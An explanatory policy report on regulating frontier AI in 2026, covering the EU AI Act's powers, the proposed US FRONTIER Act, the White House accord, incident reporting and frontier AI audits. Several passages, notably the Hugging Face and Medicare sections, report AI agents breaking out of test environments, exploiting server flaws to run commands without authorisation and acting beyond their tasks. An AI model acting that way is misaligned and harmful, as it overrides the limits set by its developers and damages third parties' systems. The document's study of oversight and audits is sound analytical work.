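# A government regulator for self-learning AI and AGI: audits, licences, legal powers, staff and funding

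## What an AI regulator does, and what exists at the end of 2026

An AI regulator is a public authority with legal power over the companies that build or run AI systems. In December 2026 the European Union and China have authorities with binding powers over the providers of general-purpose AI. The United States and the United Kingdom have no such national authority. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers and on general law, and the United States also has a growing number of state statutes. One of the main political arguments of 2026 was over whether that should change for the most capable systems.

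### The five tasks

Regulators of very different industries do much the same five things: they make rules, grant permissions, inspect, order corrections and punish violations. For a restaurant, the food authority requires raw chicken to be kept below a certain temperature, and the city issues the permit the restaurant needs to open. An inspector checks the temperature of the refrigerator. If it is too warm, the inspector orders a correction and may close the kitchen until the owner has repaired the refrigerator. If the owner keeps serving food from it anyway, the authority punishes the owner, usually with a fine.

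An authority can have some of these powers and lack others. A consumer-protection agency, for instance, can punish a false advertisement even though nobody needs a permit to advertise. But a missing power can make the others less effective. An owner can ignore a report from an inspector who cannot order repairs, and without inspections, compliance with a rule depends on the owner's honesty.

Several kinds of organisation do related work without legal power over anyone. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes standards for measuring or building something, which companies can ignore unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examines models with the developers' consent and cannot block a release. A company's own safety policy, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy of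 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may be stricter than any statute, but the company can change it.

### Basic terms

A model is the core of a modern AI system: a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output lies from the desired one and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, over and over, across trillions of words of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it as

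training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. They use it to pick out frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

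An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. An audit is broader. An independent examiner compares a developer's models, records and controls with a stated standard, and may conclude that the developer ran its evaluations badly. Registration requires a developer to identify itself to the regulator. It needs little more than a form, and the regulator makes no judgment on safety. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the regulator grants it when the applicant meets stated conditions. Public debate often confuses licensing with registration, but licensing needs officials who are competent to refuse an application.

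A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because it keeps learning from data, use or feedback. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work.

Regulators normally assume that what they inspect will stay the same. A drug regulator approves a particular compound at a particular dose, and the pills made five years later contain the same compound. With a self-learning system, the regulator may have examined the March version while the public uses the June version. Feedback from users can change the system's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. The regulator does not know how quickly its approval becomes outdated, and if it repeated the full examination after every change, it would never finish.

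AGI has no agreed test. "Most cognitive work" requires a list of tasks, a standard of human performance and a pass mark, and people who choose these differently will disagree about whether a given system qualifies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar aims at systems beyond AGI, but an early summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", which is close to the usual definition of AGI. The criteria listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. An examiner could test for those, but a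 system might pass such tests and still be poor at most human work. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 defence bill would create a Pentagon steering committee to look at AGI, and a study group like that can work with a vague term. A ban or a licence needs a precise definition, because a company has to know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

### Why the state, and why not

The first argument for state oversight is that AI can endanger people who never accepted the risk. In the summer of 2026 an AI agent of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. An agent is a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step human supervision. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found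 them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Such delays leave the people at risk without the information they need to protect themselves.

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace, WLRN reported. But a private agreement to slow down carries antitrust risk, and plaintiffs have already filed suits over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute can bind all the companies at once, and only a state can force an unwilling company to hand over its records or stop.

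However, a regulator's officials can be wrong, and their errors affect the whole industry. The science of dangerous capabilities is young, so officials may forbid something useful or, worse, certify something dangerous and so persuade everyone else to stop looking for problems. Officials who grant licences can also favour particular companies. The federal government's export licensing of AI chips has already drawn that suspicion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the report, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events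 alone does not prove otherwise. A regulator of AI models would face the same suspicion each time it approved a well-connected company's model.

Legislation is slow as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Finally, regulation may protect the largest companies from newcomers, because they can most easily afford to comply and their staff know enough to help write the rules. Opponents of regulation disagree among themselves on this last point. President Donald Trump complained in September that strong rules would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

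These objections are strongest against powers that rely heavily on officials' judgment, especially the power to refuse a licence. They are weaker against a duty to report accidents, where officials decide little and mistakes do little harm. The argument from secrecy directly supports a reporting duty, but it supports licensing only if officials can also tell safe models from unsafe ones well enough to justify the delay.

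### Who holds which powers in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Who oversees | Legal basis | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office; national authorities for many other AI systems | AI Act (2024) | Over general-purpose models, since August 2026: demand documents, evaluate models, order restriction or withdrawal, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
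| United States, federal | No dedicated regulator; Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department enforce general law | Consumer-protection, competition and criminal law; a voluntary framework (June 2026) and a voluntary accord (September 2026) | No statute specific to frontier models; general powers to investigate, sue and prosecute |
| United States, states | Attorneys general and state agencies | State statutes, among them California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties; safety audits under an Illinois law |
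| United Kingdom | Existing sector regulators; AI Security Institute tests models | Sector laws; agreements with developers | None specific to frontier models |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Interim measures on generative AI (2023); cybersecurity and data laws | For services with influence on public opinion: security assessment and filing; for public services generally: orders to correct or suspend, and penalties |

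China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public and leave out research that a company keeps to itself.

### The White House accord

The US federal arrangement is recent, and little of it is law. In June 2026 an executive order created a "voluntary framework" under which developers give government agencies and selected private partners access to frontier models for 30 days before release. The National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, decides which models count as frontier models (Breaking Defense, 2026). Federal officials also intervened over particular model releases that summer.

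On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence" and to prepare a legal definition within 60 days. In federal usage the term therefore covers ordinary AI, while in the Sanders and Casar bill it means something far more capable. Crowell & Moring list four layers in the accord:

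- Internal controls track what a model can do and how it behaves, both while the company trains it and after release. They look above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they are meant to stop the model from breaking into systems that the company never intended it to reach.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes what does not.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
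- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of both.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), but they are not legally binding. On legislation, the text states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company to choose its examiner.

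At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. A company that misses either date breaks no law. Of the five tasks, the signatories write their own rules, hire their own examiners and order their own corrections, but nobody grants permissions or imposes punishments under the accord.

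### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

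The group adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this gave the group 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of excessive regulation. Michael is to design a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). According to Hindustan Times, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings, which matters a good deal for any future regulator.

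The leaders have at times talked like regulators. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the group has no stated enforcement role. It considered no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Clayton said that any enforcement would run through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, which coordinates prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Both agencies can pursue a company for breaking existing law, but neither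 has a statute that specifies what a developer must test before releasing a frontier model.

### After the November elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate, and count 30 Democratic governors, six more than before. In one exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* gives NBC News' split by party as 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. The poll is weak evidence of demand for a regulator of frontier models, because the question combined AI with data centers, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centers.

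When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, Democrats will run its committees and be able to subpoena documents and witnesses. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A federal law to override state AI statutes has become much less likely, which leaves the states as the main source of binding American rules.

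Democrats would need Republican votes to pass most new federal statutes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump vowed on election day to veto Democratic legislation, according to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and he holds office until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

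They also disagree about how to regulate AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Other Democrats favour a federal charter like those banks hold, and Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until an agency exists. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give the main powers to the Commerce Department, is being revised.

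*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the veto as an opportunity for light regulation, since a heavier bill would have to survive it. National Law Review expects that many of the proposals will not become law before the 2028 elections and considers bills on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass.

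## Who must report to the regulator, and what it can demand to know

Thousands of companies train or adapt AI models, but only a few build anything near the frontier. A law can identify those few by the computing power they use, their revenue, their spending on AI or their models' capabilities, or it can let the regulator name them.

Capability is the criterion closest to what lawmakers worry about, but someone has to test a model to measure it. A developer that avoided testing might never learn that the law applied to it. Revenue and spending are easy to check in a company's accounts, and using them exempts start-ups and university laboratories, but neither reveals much about the model. Designation lets officials regulate a model that falls below every numerical threshold, but the company can lobby them or challenge their decision in court. The EU's AI Act and the main American bill both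 start from training compute and use some of the other criteria to make up for its weaknesses.

### Thresholds in Europe and in the FRONTIER Act

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to a Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The company that puts the model on the market, called the "provider" in the Act, can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities or reach, and can raise or lower the threshold as technology changes.

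The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply from 10²⁶ operations upward and sort the developers above that threshold by size. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and by early September it had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, then hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

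| Group | Status | Who belongs to it | Main information duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | EU, in force | More than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language | Technical documents, summary of training data |
| Model with systemic risk | EU, in force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Also notification, risk assessment, reports of serious incidents |
| Frontier developer | US, proposed | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report at each release, incident reports |
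| Large frontier developer | US, proposed | Also revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | Also registration, published safety framework, yearly audit, quarterly summary of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | US, proposed | Also revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed private body |

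A developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter a higher American tier. A laboratory funded by investors that sells nothing could therefore spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but not register, publish a safety framework or describe the risks of using its model internally. This gap is serious because nobody outside the laboratory would be using the model and able to notice its faults.

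The compute figure includes later work on the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If this takes another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶,

and the bill covers the model. It crosses the American line four-fifths of the way through the reinforcement learning. It crossed the EU's 10²⁵ about a sixth of the way through its initial training.

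Reinforcement learning uses part of its computing to generate the attempts, before any parameter changes. The bill counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts. But a developer near the threshold would have a good reason to leave them out. If they made up half of the 5 × 10²⁵, the developer would report 8.5 × 10²⁵ and stay below the threshold.

A small model can also acquire skills from a large one with far less compute. In distillation, a developer has the large model write out answers and worked solutions, then trains the small model on them. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of such text, needs only about 5% of the large model's compute, which is below even the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. It will usually be weaker overall, but it may come close in a narrow field such as finding flaws in software. The bill adds up the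 compute that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is a separate model, so the large model's compute does not count towards its total. If one company built both, the company remains covered, but it can release the small model without the report that a frontier model requires. A second company that bought access to the large model and distilled it might have no obligations to the regulator. The European Commission could designate the small model, but the bill gives no such power to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the new official who would run most of the American system.

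The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Under the bill, this official must take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10²⁶ operations with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise the thresholds. But better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower them. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ after three. The official must review the thresholds every two years, but only to decide whether to increase them. Dangerous models would gradually fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back under the law. Allowing the official to lower the thresholds as well, or to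 designate single models as the Commission can, would fix this at little cost to small companies.

### Registration and published plans

Registration is the weakest of the information powers. The House bill would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. The statement would give the company's names and offices, three contacts and its owners. A private company would list everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would list only holders of 50% or more. Officials would publish the list of registered companies without the contact details, and a company that failed to file would pay $10,000 a day.

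The EU registers models. Once a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must notify the European Commission through a confidential platform called EU SEND. The American register would list only companies, so officials would need other filings to learn what a company was training.

One such filing is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for catastrophic risks. It describes how the developer decides whether a capability is dangerous and whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects the model from theft, and how it responds to incidents. A large developer would have to publish the plan and follow it. Every frontier developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments each time it released a new or substantially changed frontier model. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction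 and send the Under Secretary the complete version. The public could compare a company's promises with its conduct, and officials could check that the redactions do not hide a failed test.

### Incident reports

Incident reports inform the regulator of what went wrong, while frameworks and release reports cover a company's plans and test results. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

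OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry that OpenAI's agents had used in May. Independent researchers revealed that case in September and claimed that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the claim and described the agents' tasks as harmless. It also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. According to Euractiv, this pattern suggests a fairly narrow reading of the duty to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

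The FRONTIER Act replaces "undue delay" with a deadline of 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. These summaries are valuable because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

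The reports are confidential, and only officials who need the information may read them. State attorneys general can also ask for copies, so the reports could end up in dozens of offices. The bill expressly exempts the private assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. It has no such clause for incident reports, so developers would have to rely on the Act's general exemption for confidential business information. A company that fears publication will write less, so the bill should give incident reports the same protection and make their contents public only through the yearly anonymous summary it already requires.

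### What the European Commission can demand

A compulsory request lets the regulator choose the questions. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies, without waiting for an incident. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for false answers.

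The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

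Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and "simple" is a legal term. The Act separates models from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. When the AI Office investigates a system, a company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

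Lawyers dispute whether the powers cover a model before its release, as Constantin (2026) noted in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so specialists doubt that the Act applies to it, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But a Commission official said the Act could apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. At that point the Commission had only requested information and had found no violation. The American bill avoids much of this dispute because it expressly names internal use.

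Interviews can reveal information that employees never wrote down. Article 75a of the AI Act allows the AI Office to question any person about the subject of an inspection, but only when it investigates a system under its direct supervision. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is one of these systems, but a model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers may not be.

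Officials with access to a model can check a developer's answers for themselves. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents leave a question open. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model, or by other technical means, including the source code.

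Before August 2026 the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By July Anthropic had let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyse Mythos, but the Commission was still negotiating its own tests, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. It wanted to make sure the tests would not endanger essential infrastructure or give Anthropic sensitive information.

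Both sides therefore have secrets to protect, and where the model runs determines whose are safer. If it stays on the developer's servers, officials never hold its weights (the trained parameters), but the developer can watch the tests and prepare for the next ones. If officials run it themselves, they can test in private, but they hold a file that criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Article 78 requires officials to request only what they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it afterwards. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). API access is enough for most tests. Officials who need to alter a model, for example to see what it does without its safeguards, could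 work on isolated machines at the developer's site without taking the weights away.

The power to inspect premises is the strongest of these, because officials can look for things that nobody offered them. Article 75a gives the AI Office this power, again only for certain systems. The American bill relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would have access to a very large developer's records, systems and staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the whole bill from Rep. Trahan's office lists no power for officials to enter a developer's offices or question its employees. Any such power would have to stay within constitutional limits on searches and compelled disclosure.

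### Whistleblowers

To use most of these powers well, officials must know what to ask about, and a company's employees often know first. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, Mätzler reports, and EU law protects people from retaliation if they report violations. Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have a separate right to complain under Article 89. A well-supported complaint can lead the Office to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq.

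California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess critical risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but the Under Secretary must review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's. The sponsors' summary contains nothing on retaliation, so an engineer who used the federal channel would have to rely on other laws for protection. A duty to review reports from current and former employees would add little work and might uncover an incident that the developer chose not to report.

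### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file, according to an OpenAI email quoted in ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

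The agent broke in on 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach and about 29 more to report it, which together make the 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

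The bill's 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the 55-day delay, because it runs only from when the developer has grounds to believe an incident has occurred. The quarterly summary would not reliably have helped either, since a quarter is longer than 55 days. A duty to monitor agents while they work and to review their connections to outside systems would address the delay directly. The Under Secretary could add this duty to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

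The deadline would have mattered most in the 29 days after 12 August. The report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Under the bill, it might have argued that it did not yet have a reasonable belief, but that would be hard to maintain when its own security team had documented the breach. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department in Washington, and the bill's reporting rules include no duty to warn the system's owner. Australia would have gained those 26 days only if American officials had passed the warning on.

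The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. A published contact for urgent reports would have avoided the day and a half that the report sat in a mailbox. Services Australia spent much of the remaining time confirming the flaw and briefing its executives, and it rated the incident "low" in impact, none of which would have been changed by a duty on OpenAI.

It is also uncertain whether the bill would have required a report at all, even if the internal model had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them do not fit the known facts:

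- Nobody gained access to OpenAI's model weights.
- The breach did not cause the harm that a catastrophic risk involves, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).
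- The agent got around the portal's defences, but nothing published so far shows that it deceived OpenAI to escape OpenAI's own controls.

The fourth kind is "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Australia could argue that OpenAI had lost control of an agent that broke into a government server without instructions. OpenAI could reply that it could have stopped the agent at any time and that the agent kept no lasting access. Both readings are reasonable, and a company facing a penalty of up to $1 million a day should not have to guess between them. California's law, which was already in force in June, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it appears to have required no report.

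The bill could instead cover any case in which a model enters someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage. The definition would need a limit, because agents run billions of times and reports on every blocked request would overwhelm the regulator. Developers could report actual break-ins within 72 hours, warn the system's owner at the same time, and include failed attempts in the quarterly summary.

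## How an audit works, and who checks the auditors

Registration, published plans and incident reports all give the regulator the company's own account of itself. In an audit, somebody else checks that account. The auditor may be trying to answer any of three questions:

- Did the company follow its own safety policy?
- Is the policy adequate?
- Is the model safe enough?

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own policy largely from dates, logs and signatures, but that is a separate question from whether the policy is adequate or the model is safe enough. A developer that tests for two days, as its policy requires, has complied even if two days is far too short. Another developer may break a strict policy with a model that could do very little harm. To judge whether a policy is adequate, the auditor has to know what a good one would contain, and experts still disagree about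 that. Whether a model is safe enough depends on tests, but also on how much risk the public should accept, which no auditor can measure.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has published a framework in which it promises to test each new model's hacking skills before employees use the model widely, to run untested agents only in a sealed environment, and to let its head of safety block a release. An outside auditor checks whether the developer kept these promises over the past year.

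The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, and a narrow scope can make the rest of the work worthless. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how such audits should work, point out that developers run many models at once. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer safeguards, so the auditor asks for a list of every model in use. A company may also defend its public interface carefully but leave the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards. If the audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, that framework is the standard. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the auditor would need criteria that apply to all developers, and Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set that was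 detailed enough.

The auditor then needs access to documents, staff, computer logs and the model. Developers reasonably fear leaks, so the auditor may have to work on the developer's premises and leave all notes there. Advisers in company takeovers accept similar rules when a bidder must see a competitor's secrets. If the developer refuses a request, the auditor records the refusal in the report. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer gives no good reason for refusing.

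The auditor starts with the company's records to find out which models to test. He or she compares the company's list of models with its records of computing use, and asks the company to explain any large training run that produced nothing on the list. The auditor also picks one model and traces its history. Suppose the company promised to finish the hacking test before employees used the model, but 4,000 employees began using it on 3 March and the test ended on 21 March. The company broke its promise for 18 days, whatever the test found. The auditor then interviews the head of safety without other managers present and asks when he or she last blocked a release. If the answer is "never", the head of safety may not have the power to do so in practice.

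Next the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests on the same version of the model to check the reported scores. The auditor also runs tests that the company has not seen, some of them with the model's safeguards switched off, because a thief or a careless engineer could remove those safeguards. The company must not keep the questions, because it could train its next model on them. The auditor can also hide a unique string of characters in the test files. If a later model can complete the string, somebody probably trained it on the test.

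The developer may read the draft findings and correct factual mistakes, and the final report records its objections. Here it might object that the 4,000 employees had all taken a security course. The auditor would include the objection but still report a breach, because the framework makes no exception for employees who have taken one.

To correct the problem, the company could install a lock that keeps ordinary accounts from opening a new model until someone enters its test result. A reminder to staff would do little. A few weeks later, the auditor returns and tries to open an untested model from an ordinary account. This may take only an afternoon, but without it the auditor has only the company's word that the lock works.

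### Four levels of assurance

Even a careful auditor can miss problems if time or access is limited. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, while an audit at the highest level is meant to catch a company that is actively lying.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
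|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an API, some internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in the documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the model, logs, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
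| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

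The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only the lowest level achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year and the other two in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests models, among the first audits at the lowest level. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

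Money is a minor obstacle. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, and an audit costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15% to that. People who can do the work are much scarcer than money. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, and these organisations would gain from a large private market in audits. But the table is more credible because it shows how little the short examinations these organisations now perform can establish.

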